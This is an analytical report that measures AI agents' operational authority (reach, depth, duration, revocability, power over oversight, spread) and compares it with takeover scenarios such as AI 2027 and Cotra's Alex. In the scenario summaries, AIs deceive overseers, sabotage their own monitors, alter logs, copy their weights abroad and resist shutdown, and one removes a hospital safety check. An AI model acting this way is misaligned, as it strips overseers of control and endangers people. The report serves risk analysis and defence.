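# How much authority AI systems are projected to hold, compared with what AI takeover scenarios assume

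## What is operational authority, and how is it measured?

Operational authority is what a system may do to running machines, networks and services without a new human decision. A script that restarts a web server whenever it stops responding has a little of it. Organisations have begun to give some to AI agents, programs in which a language model plans a task and carries it out with software tools. An agent has operational authority over a machine if it is allowed to repair the machine without an engineer's approval, but not if it only drafts the repair for an engineer to carry out.

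Accounts of AI takeover give AI systems far more of this authority than roadmaps, forecasts and official guidance do. Takeover accounts describe a misaligned system, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, seizing computers, networks or infrastructure. By then the system administers whole fleets of machines, keeps its access despite attempts to revoke it, and can switch off human oversight in many sectors at once. This report calls these powers assumed authority. It uses projected authority for what roadmaps, forecasts and official guidance describe, which is confined to one domain, limited in advance and open to withdrawal. Part of the apparent gap could come from vocabulary, since one writer may mean what a system is able to do and another what it is permitted to do.

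### Capability, affordance and permission

A useful vocabulary for keeping these apart comes from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests advanced AI models for deception. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, use "capability" for what a system can do under ideal conditions, with good prompting and enough resources. They then mostly set capability aside, because researchers do not agree on which capabilities could lead to humans losing control, or at what threshold. Their framework rests on three things that the people deploying a system can inspect and change today:

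- Deployment context is the use case together with the environment. A model that transliterates archive documents for an army and a model inside the army's targeting system are both military deployments, but only the second is high-stakes.
- Affordances are the resources and opportunities through which a system can affect the world, such as an internet connection, a mail server or a place to run code.
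- Permissions are the authorisations to use its capabilities through those affordances.

A system can have an affordance without permission to use it, or permission without the affordance. For example, it might be able to reach a social media site and read posts but not be allowed to publish, or be allowed to publish but have no connection to the site. Some affordances also lead to others. Access to cloud account creation and credential management lets a system allocate computing resources to itself or raise its own privileges, whereas email lets it write to people.

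A system that is capable of an action and has a working connection to carry it out, but lacks permission, is worrying because only enforcement can prevent the action. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a research agent that can construct a valid request to a broker though it isn't authorized to place orders. According to the same paper, instructions in a prompt may steer an agent but do not by themselves create an enforceable boundary. Stix and colleagues mention a system that deleted an entire database despite an instruction not to modify the code.

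Operational authority is narrower than permission. An agent that may delete databases but needs a manager to approve each deletion has permission but no operational authority, because it cannot delete one on its own.

Some companies deliberately give AI systems less authority than the systems are capable of handling. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compares this to requiring sign-off from employees who could do a job unaided, and describes two systems at ExxonMobil. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could run the whole sequence alone, but a human approves the consequential steps because a bad repair can corrupt other data downstream. The other helps engineers who face about 20,000 field reports a year. It only advises, because a wrong equipment choice can't be undone once the equipment is down the well. Both cases come from one firm,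 so they show that separating capability from authority is workable, but not that it is common.

### Granted or taken, formal or effective

Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) describes two routes by which an AI system could gain dangerous amounts of authority. In the human-led route, developers and deployers grant it authority by deliberately integrating it into high-stakes settings with extensive permissions. In the AI-led route, the system takes authority by exploiting vulnerabilities to widen its access beyond what its operators intended. Apollo expects that the two may mix in practice. Stix and colleagues warn that future systems might manipulate poorly informed users into handing over permissions. Authority gained by such deception counts as taken, even though the records would show an ordinary approval.

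Authority can also be formal, meaning what the rules and settings allow, or effective, meaning control in practice. Zheng and colleagues note that an agent confined to advice can still degrade human decisions. If ExxonMobil's engineers accepted every recommendation unread (nothing suggests that they do), the advisory system would in effect be choosing the equipment. Stix and colleagues make a more technical point, that once a system may run arbitrary code on a machine, it can do so without its overseer's knowledge, and the human is "practically no longer in the loop". An auditor can measure formal authority fairly easily by reading the settings, but effective authority is harder to measure because it requires watching how often people overrule the system.

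### Accounts, roles, credentials and control planes

Most formal authority over computers consists of entries in access-control software. An account is the identity a computer system uses to recognise a person or program. A credential proves that a request comes from that account. NIST's *Glossary*, from the US standards institute, defines a credential more narrowly, as the record that ties an identity to something its holder controls, such as a cryptographic key. In everyday use, the word also covers the password, key or token itself, and anyone who steals one of those can act as the account.

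A role is a named set of permissions. Microsoft's *What is Azure RBAC?*, an introduction to access control on the company's cloud platform, describes a grant as a combination of an account ("who"), a role ("what") and a scope ("where"). The scope can be a single resource or a whole subscription, and a role granted at a higher level also applies to everything below it. Among the built-in roles, a Reader can only view resources, while a Contributor can create and manage resources of every type but cannot give anyone else access. A User Access Administrator manages other people's access, and an Owner can do all of this.

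Microsoft's *What is Azure role-based access control (Azure RBAC)?* sets out what happens when a request arrives. The account obtains a token, which lists the groups it belongs to, and attaches it to the request. Azure looks up every role assignment and every deny assignment that covers the target. If a deny assignment applies, Azure blocks the request. Otherwise it works out what the account's roles permit by subtraction:

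Actions − NotActions = effective management permissions

The request goes through if the action remains after the subtraction and any attached conditions hold. "Effective" in this formula covers only what the software will allow, which is narrower than its meaning in "effective authority". The Contributor role starts with a wildcard covering every management operation and then excludes some, including creating and deleting role assignments. A Contributor could therefore delete every server in a subscription but could not make anyone an administrator. Roles also add up, so a narrow role doesn't restrict an account that also has a broad one. To withdraw access, an administrator removes the role assignment.

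Microsoft uses "control plane" in two senses. In *Azure control plane and data plane*, it is the layer where customers create and manage resources, while the data plane is where they use them. An operator creates a virtual machine through the control plane and logs in to it through the data plane. Protection on one layer may not extend to the other. For example, a lock that stops users deleting a database does not stop them deleting its contents with queries. In *Design an enterprise access architecture*, the control plane is the system that enforces decisions about who gets access, usually the company's identity directory, and staff deploy and configure systems at scale from a neighbouring management plane. An intruder who captures either of these planes can often control the business systems beneath them indirectly. For takeover scenarios, the term is most useful in a broad sense that covers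 any central system from which someone can configure, update or switch off many machines. Fleet-wide administration, the power to change every machine or account in one or more organisations, usually runs through such a system.

### Six measures

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends that a grant of authority to an agent name the resource, the operation, any limits on values, the expiry date, the approvals it needs and whether the agent may pass it on. *AI-GRACE* (2026) includes similar terms, along with conditions for revocation, in an "operating envelope". This is a kind of action envelope, the set of actions that humans have approved in advance for a system to take by itself. Four of the six measures below come more or less directly from lists like these. The last two matter because a takeover has to get past the people watching and work in more than one place.

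Reach is the number of systems an actor can affect: one service, a group of machines, an organisation's whole fleet, or the fleets of many organisations.

Depth has four steps: read, propose, change and administer. Administering includes deciding who else may act. Proposing may need no more software permission than reading, so the difference is in what people do with the output. Numbered authority ladders, which run from advice to action without case-by-case approval, mostly measure depth. Security teams try to limit reach and depth to what a task requires, a principle called least privilege. This principle is hard to apply to agents. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, ask how to apply it when an agent's required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed", and they leave the question open for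 public comment.

Duration is the time until authority lapses if nobody renews it. At the short end, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and cyber agencies from four other countries, recommends credentials that expire when the job is complete. Standing access has no end date. Persistent access also survives restarts, changed passwords and attempts to remove it.

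Revocability concerns who can withdraw the authority, how fast, and whether the holder can prevent it. It is independent of duration, so even a permanent grant is highly revocable if any administrator can cancel it within a minute. Revocability also depends on how the system is designed. The Australian Signals Directorate warns about systems that check permissions only at start-up, because an old "allow" decision can remain usable after it should have ended.

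Power over oversight is the ability to alter the logs, alarms, monitoring tools and staff accounts that people would use to notice and stop a problem. The Australian guidance recommends keeping agents in enclaves with no write access to logs, holding any request to delete logs until a human reviews it, and barring agents from modifying their own privileges.

Spread is the number of sectors in which one system holds authority at the same time. It differs from reach because a system that reaches 50,000 laptops at one bank is still in only one sector. The count depends on which list of sectors is used. Stix and colleagues cite a European Union directive that lists eleven highly critical sectors, including energy, banking, health and drinking water. The American list leaves out some of those and includes dams and nuclear reactors.

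### Three actors compared

Suppose a company has one agent that may restart a single service, another that may patch every laptop, and an administrator who can create other administrators. The measures apply equally whether the administrator is a person or a program.

| Measure | Restarts one service | Patches every laptop | Creates administrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | One service | The whole laptop fleet | Every system that relies on the company's directory |
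| Depth | Change, by one operation | Change, and close to administer if write access is broad | Administer |
| Duration | Minutes, with a new credential for each incident | Standing, because patches keep coming | Standing, and can outlast the original account |
| Revocability | High | High for the account, lower for software already installed | Low |
| Power over oversight | None, unless the service is itself a monitor | Slight or serious, depending on write access | Near total within the company |
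| Spread | One sector | One sector | One sector, or more if the company runs IT for others |

The patching agent is the hardest to score because its job title and its settings can suggest different scores. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a nearly identical agent, which an organisation gives broad write access to company devices so that it can install updates. A malicious insider outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a security patch on all machines and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it. The scenario is hypothetical, but the mechanism is ordinary. If the same agent could write only signed updates to one folder, it would score almost zero on power over oversight.

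The administrator may start with no direct access to any laptop, but an account that can assign roles can give itself the missing role and then use it to gain access. Microsoft describes the identity control plane as the layer governing who can hold privileged roles and how an organisation assigns, elevates and revokes them. An administrator with that power can use it to resist removal, by creating a spare account before losing the first or by removing the colleagues who would have stepped in. Microsoft's deployment guidance lists disabling detection and creating persistent access among the things an attacker can do with a privileged identity, human or not. Its remedies include temporary elevation with approval, in place of permanent privilege, and emergency accounts for recovery. Temporary elevation limits how long the administrator holds the power, but an account created during an approved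 hour still exists afterwards unless someone notices and removes it.

The largest increase from the restarting agent to the patching agent is in reach. The patching agent and the administrator may be able to affect the same laptops, but they differ greatly in revocability and power over oversight. Adding the six scores together would hide these differences, and an agent that only reads data in eleven sectors could tie with an administrator who controls one hospital. Reach, duration and spread have natural units, so differences in them can be expressed as ratios, while depth, revocability and power over oversight can only be ranked, so differences in them can at best be counted in steps. Within that limit, the question is on which measures assumed and projected authority differ, and by how much.

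## What authority do AI seizure scenarios assume, and how does the AI get it?

Seizure scenarios, which are detailed accounts of an AI takeover, mostly end with the AI holding nearly all authority. They differ in how much authority it has at the start and how it gains more. In some, companies and governments grant it authority step by step, while in others it begins with little more than an internet connection and takes the rest.

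### Authority in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps in the most detail. The team ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took feedback from more than 100 people. The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, and splits into two endings in October 2027. In the "slowdown" ending humans stay in control, and in the "race" ending an AI takes over in 2030.

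These scenarios are not evidence that a takeover will happen. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, says that a vague story is more likely to be true, but a detailed one gives people specific hypotheses to examine. The detail is useful for studying authority because a writer who describes every step has to decide who allowed the AI to do what.

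In this story, people begin by delegating small decisions to AI. In 2025 most want their AI assistants to ask before buying anything, but over the next few years they get used to letting the assistants make small purchases without asking. By the summer of 2027, OpenBrain's managers consult a model called Agent-3 about allocating resources and handling the government. They are sceptical at first but become less so as its short-term advice turns out well.

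In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 arrives in September 2027. It is the first model willing to scheme against its developer, OpenBrain, which runs 300,000 copies of it at about 50 times human thinking speed. Agent-4 soon has significant control over OpenBrain's daily operation. It also handles the company's cybersecurity, because it is better at hacking than any human and OpenBrain fears Chinese infiltration. The scenario does not list Agent-4's accounts and roles, but whoever runs a company's security usually has administrator rights over many of its systems.

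At this stage oversight still partly works. Copies of Agent-3 check every line of code. They find that Agent-4 does better on some alignment tasks when researchers add random noise to it, which suggests it has been sabotaging them. Probes of its internal activity also pick up a lot of thinking about deception and takeover, some of it during unrelated work. The safety team wants to freeze Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3. A whistleblower leaks the team's memo, and the government sets up an Oversight Committee with the company. Because the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

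The two endings diverge here. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down, so Agent-4's authority in October 2027 is large but revocable, and two changed votes would have ended it. In August, officials and OpenBrain had also agreed on a system for shutting down any data centre where they detected something suspicious, but nobody uses it in the race ending.

Agent-4 doesn't try to escape either. As long as it looks aligned, OpenBrain will keep trusting it with more, including the design of its successor. It builds that successor, Agent-5, around the single aim of making the world safe for Agent-4, and in November OpenBrain deploys Agent-5 internally. Agent-5 makes sure that the committee sees evidence that encourages trust and never sees evidence that would alarm it. It also produces prototypes of what it could do with more autonomy:

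- optimise power plants and data centres
- develop profitable products
- lobby the government on OpenBrain's behalf
- work with the military on weapons research and on cyberattacks against China

OpenBrain grants Agent-5 more autonomy in all of these areas. The company leaves the monitoring system in place, but Agent-5 designed much of it and is trying to sabotage it.

In December, leading members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders get direct access to Agent-5, which formally only advises them. Kokotajlo and his co-authors think Agent-5 could plausibly attempt an open coup, but that this would be risky because humans could probably still "pull the plug". They add that December is probably the last month in which humans have any plausible chance of keeping control. In their scenario, even though Agent-5 outperforms people at every mental task and has corrupted its own monitors,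 people must keep giving it authority for several more months before it is safe from shutdown.

By mid-2028, Agent-5 completely controls OpenBrain's computing power, which was about a fifth of the world total in August 2027. It still formally needs permission for high-level decisions, but the authorities almost always accept its recommendations. Older models still nominally monitor it, but the monitoring no longer works.

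In the later steps, this authority extends beyond one company and into the physical world. Agent-5 convinces American commanders that China is building terrifying new weapons, and they put aside their discomfort about taking humans out of the loop. In Beijing, Chinese AIs make the same argument about America. Both governments create special economic zones where they waive regulations and let AI act as central planner, and by the end of 2028 the zones are producing a million robots a month. In 2029 the two countries agree to replace their AIs with a jointly designed one, Consensus-1, which secretly inherits the goals of both earlier AIs. In early 2030 Consensus-1 still gets permission before building in areas where people live, and it has little trouble doing so. In the middle of that year it kills almost everyone.

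| Measure | September 2027 | December 2027 | Mid-2028 | Early 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Much of one company | The company, plus work with the military | All of the company's computing power, plus users everywhere | Factories, robots and weapons worldwide |
| Depth | Change, and probably administer for security | The same in the company; mostly propose in government | Administer in the company; propose elsewhere, with near-automatic acceptance | Administer |
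| Duration | Standing | Standing | Standing, and hard to end | Persistent |
| Revocability | High, by committee vote | Humans could probably still "pull the plug" | On paper only | None |
| Power over oversight | Some, through its security role | Large, since it designed much of its own monitoring | Complete | Complete |
| Spread | One sector | Technology, energy and defence, with advice to government | Much of the economy | Every sector |

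The race ending starts with a real grant of authority, which the AI then extends by deceiving the people who made it. OpenBrain's records would contain an approval for nearly every entry in this table, but from November 2027 Agent-5 controls the evidence on which people base their approvals. Authority that an AI gains by deception counts as taken.

A sceptic's main objection could be that real institutions would not go along with this. AI 2027 deliberately avoids giving Agent-5 any power to hypnotise people with words. It describes ordinary office politics and lobbying, and argues that the plot would hold even if Agent-5 were only as good at these as a typical corporate lobbyist. It is fairly easy to believe that the committee would approve the November grants, because it already wants to beat China and has already decided that things are probably fine. Agreement is harder to believe for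 weapons and economic planning, where it would have to come from many officials in separate organisations. The story depends on rivalry to secure it, because at each step the people who could refuse believe that refusing would give the other country the lead.

### How the dates have moved

*AI 2027* gives exact dates. In a November 2025 note, the team said that 2027 was their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence when they published, but that their medians were somewhat later. According to Lifland on AXRP, the overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder, which the story places in March 2027, was 2030. In July 2025 the team updated its forecast and moved the median for that milestone a year and a half later.

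The dates have since moved earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the group behind the scenario, moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported slightly shorter timelines in August.

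The largest change came on November 10, 2026. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will likely arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* cites METR, which measures AI capabilities. METR estimated that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. On those figures, the acceleration due to AI is five months ahead of the story.

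The forecast is now close to the story, in which the same milestone falls in August 2027. But these milestones measure capability, not authority. A company could own a superhuman researcher and keep it away from its security systems. At most, the new date means that companies would have to decide sooner whether to grant an AI the authority Agent-4 has in the story.

### Starting with almost nothing

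In *AI Takeover Scenario with Scaled LLMs*, the AI seizes most of its authority. A company, Magma, trains a language model to maximise profit, first in a simulation and then by having it run a real business. Magma gives the model only a command line and open internet access, but carelessly does very little monitoring. While trying out ways to make money, the model breaks into a small bank, and because the theft pays so well, the training process reinforces the behaviour. The model moves on to larger targets. Limits on its network traffic get in the way, so it gains administrator access to another company's data centre and starts a second copy of itself there, followed by another in China.

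The humans in this story respond fairly sensibly, but too slowly. About 20 hours after the first break-in, Magma's developers are investigating an anomaly from the night before. They work out what has happened and the board orders the power off, which takes another couple of hours. Convincing the US government to shut down the second data centre takes eight more. Investigators then spend ten hours discovering that other copies of the AI are running in China, Iran and Europe, where American orders don't apply. Some of those copies bargain with the Chinese and Iranian governments for computing power, so even in this scenario governments eventually grant the AI part of its authority. Two weeks after the first break-in, the AI is designing robots to replace people.

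In the scenario, humans could switch off any one of these data centres within hours but never manage to switch off all of them. The author concludes that, for an AI of roughly human ability, copying its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to other data centres is a crucial step in almost any takeover. If so, preventing a model from accessing its own weights would be a very promising defence.

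A critic in the comments found the beginning implausible. The critic argued that to train a model to run a company, Magma would need a realistic simulation of a company, which comes close to simulating the whole world. The critic also expected any firm to watch such a system closely, using both people and other AI models. The author conceded that the set-up was not very likely but replied that, according to some engineers, teams sometimes leave a training run unwatched for a day. The objection still seems strong, because the plot depends on those 20 unwatched hours, and a monitor that raised the alarm at the first bank would probably have stopped the AI.

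MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, assumes a much more capable AI and describes far fewer steps. It expects a superintelligence to act covertly until it is confident of success. Until then, the AI would improve itself, acquire hardware and manipulate or pay people to help, who might not know they were working for an AI. Eventually it would build its own fast-replicating machinery or organisms. MIRI calls predicting the details "a relatively doomed venture", partly because such a system would favour strategies that people don't foresee. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, tells a longer story in which the AI also takes most of its authority rather than being given it.

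Permissions matter very little in MIRI's account. MIRI expects people to delegate more and more infrastructure to AI for economic reasons, but it also counts systems that an AI could hack. Once the AI has built its own infrastructure, there are no human administrators to lock out. The six measures fit this case poorly because they were designed for control over machines that somebody else already runs. The account is also hard to test against any plan for deploying AI, because if the AI is capable enough to get around every limit, no evidence about the limits can count against the account.

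Holden Karnofsky has argued that AIs could defeat humanity without being superintelligent, because there could be so many of them. Suppose that it takes 10³⁰ computer operations to train the first human-level AI and 10¹⁴ operations per second to run it. The computing power that went into training would then be enough for

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds of work, or about 300 million years.

That is 300 million copies working for one year, more than a thousand times the staff of Google. The inputs to this estimate are rough. Others have pointed out that a developer might spend nearly all its money on training and have little left to run copies. Karnofsky replied that the model would soon attract money once it had shown it was valuable.

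Karnofsky's argument is mostly about whether humans could stop an army of AIs by turning off the servers. To prevent this, the AIs would need what he calls a headquarters, meaning property and servers that are safe from shutdown. Human allies might rent one for them, or they might keep using a company's servers while faking the records of what they do there. By default, he expects that companies will by then have put AIs to work throughout the economy, perhaps including military drones, which would give the AIs wide authority before any conflict began. He doesn't think a takeover strictly requires this. If companies ran only a few human-level AIs, one that escaped could still buy or break into enough computers to multiply, and it would have little competition for them. Both scenarios assume that the AIs would cooperate against humans, though Karnofsky accepts that it is unclear whether they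 would share enough goals to do so.

### Access through deployment

*Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (Cotra, 2022) describes a company, also called Magma, that trains a model called Alex to do scientific research. In the lab phase, Alex has almost no authority. It runs only on Magma's servers and cannot freely exchange information with the internet, and Magma's engineers can easily shut it down or restore an earlier version. Alex behaves well because doing so earns reward, but it deceives its trainers where deception earns more.

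Then Magma deploys hundreds of thousands or millions of copies of Alex. They get internet access and whatever other connections their research requires. They design chips and robots, write software, order chemicals, send emails and make payments. A company could authorise all of this without giving Alex administrator rights over anybody else's network. Human control weakens because the copies do too much, too fast, for Magma's researchers to judge individual decisions. Cotra compares the researchers to someone from 1700 watching a sped-up film of events up to 2022. They end up rewarding Alex according to crude signs, such as whether profits are rising.

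The copies seize control only in the last step. Once they are powerful enough to win, taking over the data centre that records their rewards would bring them more reward than continuing to obey. Cotra thinks most other goals Alex might have would also give it a reason to take over. If Magma caught and punished an early attempt, Alex would probably learn to wait until it could succeed.

This argument assumes that companies race to build the most powerful models they can, that training on human feedback keeps working as models grow, and that companies take only basic precautions against a takeover. Cotra defends the conclusion given these assumptions but doesn't defend the assumptions themselves, and she considers this exact story very unlikely. She expects slower progress, more specialised models and no clean break between the lab and the outside world. If a model keeps learning through years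 of deployment, there may be no single decision to give it authority to act on the world, and so no obvious occasion to refuse.

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) keeps the characters and timeline of *AI 2027*. The main changes are that OpenBrain now has two American competitors only a month behind it and that Agent-4 resists being shut down.

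In one small case early in this version, people do withdraw an AI's authority. A hospital network asks a competitor's model, Neuro-2, to update software for dispensing medication. To make the system faster, the model removes a safety check that rarely triggers, and four intensive-care patients die. The developer immediately takes Neuro-2 off the market.

Agent-4 is harder to remove, because OpenBrain has involved it heavily in cybersecurity. It expects the company to discover its misalignment, so it lets Chinese hackers steal its weights the next time they try, and hides the theft. It also alters its own behaviour logs before a government test. The President still orders OpenBrain to terminate every running copy, and China's DeepCent freezes the stolen copies. By then, Agent-4 has sent its weights to several small computing centres around the world.

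Next, Agent-4 publishes its weights openly and offers its services to dozens of governments, promising that they can watch everything it does and switch it off if it stops serving them. More than a dozen countries refuse American terms for an alternative and start using Agent-4, at first for low-stakes tasks. As tensions rise, many put it in charge of targeting for drones and missiles. Where governments keep it out of such systems, it plants hidden access in whatever military software it can reach. Each government could in principle disconnect its own copy, but none can withdraw the model as a whole, because anybody with enough computers can run it.

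Even with this authority, Agent-4 and its Chinese ally estimate only a 10% chance of a successful takeover, and neither has got into any country's nuclear command systems. They negotiate a share of outer space instead. The Project wrote this outcome partly because the alternative, a world war, was harder to model, so it is weak evidence about how much authority a takeover would need. But it shows that people who take takeover seriously can imagine an AI that has authority over weapons in many countries and still doesn't expect to win.

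### Routes and stages

The scenarios fall into three groups according to how the AI gets most of its authority. In Cotra's story and Karnofsky's version with widespread AIs, humans grant most of it, and the AIs take the rest at the end. In *AI 2027* and the version with rival AIs, humans first give the AI a large role inside one company. The AI then extends that role, through deception in *AI 2027* and through sabotage and escape in the version with rival AIs. In the scaled-LLM scenario, MIRI's account and Karnofsky's version with few AIs, the AI takes nearly all of its authority. The first two groups are not sharply distinct, because Alex, the AI in Cotra's story, also uses deception to pass its safety tests.

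The table below applies the scoring used for *AI 2027* to the other scenarios. MIRI doesn't specify a starting position, so its superintelligence has only one row.

| AI and stage | Reach | Depth | Duration | Revocability | Power over oversight | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alex, in the lab | Training tasks on Magma's servers | Change, within those tasks | Until engineers reset it | High | None | None |
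| Alex, some time after deployment | One company's research and its dealings with the outside world | Change | Standing | Falling | Growing, as humans lose track | Several industries |
| Widespread human-level AIs, before conflict | Many companies | Mostly change | Standing | High for each server, lower for all together | Slight, unless they fake records | Many sectors |
| Agent-4 with rivals, September 2027 | Much of one company | Change, and probably administer for security | Standing | Fairly high | Large, through its security role | One sector |
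| Agent-4 with rivals, December 2027 | Systems in more than a dozen countries | Change, and administer where it has broken in | Persistent | Low | Large in host countries | Several, including defence |
| Profit-maximising model, before the first break-in | One small business | Change | Standing | High | Slight, though hardly anyone is watching | One sector |
| Profit-maximising model, two weeks later | Data centres in several countries | Administer | Persistent | Low | Large | Many sectors |
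| Superintelligence, at takeover | Worldwide | Administer, partly over machines it built | Persistent | None | Complete | Every sector |

None of these AIs starts with high scores on all six measures. The widespread AIs come closest to a high score on spread, but each has a limited job. Agent-4 starts with depth and some power over oversight, but only within one company. Alex and the profit-maximising model start with very little. The powers people associate with takeover stories, such as irrevocable control across many sectors, appear only in the later rows.

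Plans for real deployments are therefore best compared with the early stages of these stories. If a roadmap has an AI agent managing a telecoms network in 2028, that agent is still early in its deployment, and the fair comparison is with Agent-4 in September 2027 or Alex soon after deployment. Comparing it with Consensus-1 would make the gap in authority look much larger, but even in *AI 2027* no AI has that much authority until humans have approved successive extensions for more than two years.

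How an AI gets authority also matters, because roadmaps and official guidance describe only what humans intend to grant. If they are right that grants will stay narrow, the steps in *AI 2027* where OpenBrain and the military widen Agent-5's role are less plausible. This is much weaker evidence against the scaled-LLM scenario, in which Magma never meant its model to have access to anyone's data centre. That scenario depends on whether narrow limits would hold against a system trying to get past them.

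## Would a seizure need all of that authority?

By the end of most seizure scenarios the AI holds every power at once, but a scenario can give an AI more than it needs. How much it needs depends on the outcome, and debates about takeover often run three outcomes together:

- Serious damage means deaths or destruction on a large scale, after which people are still in charge.
- Lasting loss of control means that people can no longer stop the AI, or can stop it only at enormous cost.
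- Seizure means that the AI directs the computers, infrastructure or institutions that people used to direct, and can keep doing so.

If an AI escapes onto rented servers in twenty countries and resists every attempt to remove it, people have lost control of it, but it doesn't govern anything. A hijacked fleet of lorries could kill hundreds of people in an afternoon, and its owner could regain control of it by the evening.

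### Damage and the Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND, a nonprofit American research organisation, designed an exercise around a scenario called Robot Insurgency, which begins with damage and moves on to loss of control. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs that RAND conducted over two months from spring 2025. The players acted as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, a group of senior officials who advise the president. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

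In the first turn, a cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power supplies. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, there are reports of similar attacks worldwide, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that the attackers are AI agents outside anyone's control. The agents have spread through digital systems around the world and are taking over factories. They don't communicate, and their motives are unknown.

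The players could agree to some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots. Most other choices depended on who had attacked. The players wanted to prepare for Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait if it was China, but they needed China's help to lock down networks if it was a rogue AI, and they could hardly do both.

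The players also had no good way to switch off selected machines. They didn't know which ones were most vulnerable, or whether the government could coordinate a shutdown with all the companies that make and run them. To list the infrastructure they wanted to protect, they fell back on the government's standard list of critical sectors. In the second turn they wanted to counterattack but weren't sure how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. Players in one run pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telecommunications networks that any response would rely on. Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible because the agents had already spread so far.

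That pessimism depends partly on the exercise's premise. RAND's designers decided how far the agents had spread, so the exercise is evidence about how ready the government is, not about whether real agents could spread that far. It is more informative about oversight. The agents gained a week without having to disable the government's monitoring, because officials could see the attack but couldn't tell who was behind it.

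An attacker might not need much formal authority to do this kind of damage. Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025), in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, argue that a flaw common to many robots could let an attacker send instructions to all of them. In their example, drones and self-driving vehicles carry explosives to oil and gas tanks around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, while other vehicles block the roads and railways. That would endanger a million people and disrupt a third of the country's container shipping capacity. In a simpler example from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), an attacker switches digital thermostats on and off every few minutes, and the resulting power surges burn out transformers that can take years to replace. The attacker would have to control a great many thermostats but wouldn't need an account at any power company.

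### What loss of control requires

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a broad review of the evidence on AI risks, counts a situation as loss of control only if AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, the report says, the systems must have sufficient capabilities and tend to use them against human control, and people must deploy them where they "have or can gain" the access to do harm. That last condition covers authority an AI takes as well as authority it is given, so an AI could meet it even if nobody meant to give it much.

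The review lists several relevant capabilities, including an AI system's ability to plan, deceive, persuade, evade oversight and copy itself to new machines. It treats authority as part of the deployment environment, which it describes in much the same terms as Stix and colleagues do.

Experts disagree about all three conditions. Some believe AI will never develop the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time, while others consider human extinction plausible. They also disagree about which combination of capabilities would be enough, and a fixed list is unlikely to settle this. According to the first edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the minimum capability needed depends on which tools and infrastructure people let the AI use, and it rises as oversight improves. Capability and authority can therefore partly replace each other. A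 mediocre system that already runs a power grid might be about as dangerous as an outstanding one with only an internet connection.

In February 2026 the review judged that existing systems could not cause a loss of control, partly because agents failed on longer tasks. But the length of task they could handle had been doubling about every seven months, so that reason would soon be out of date. In September, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) still listed gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown among the things AI would have to get much better at. It also mentioned recent cases of agents acting autonomously and maliciously.

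The review covers only cases where AI systems actively undermine control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also counts cases where people passively cede control, and notes that people might deliberately release highly autonomous systems. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, describes people depending on AI for so long that they lose essential skills or cannot collectively decide to switch it off. People could then lose effective authority while keeping all their formal authority.

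### RAND's extinction study

Extinction is harder to bring about than a seizure, and RAND has studied it separately. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They asked whether an AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would want to. Vermeer explains the results through three cases in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, published in Scientific American.

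- Nuclear war would probably leave survivors, even if an AI could launch all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads. People are too numerous and too scattered, and the explosions would throw up less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.
- Pathogens are a plausible threat. A single disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. A combination of pathogens could come close to killing everyone, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.
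- Ordinary climate change would not cause extinction, because people could move towards the poles. A few hundred megatons of much stronger greenhouse gases could, and that is less than the mass of plastic people make each year. The AI would have to arrange the production without international monitors stopping it.

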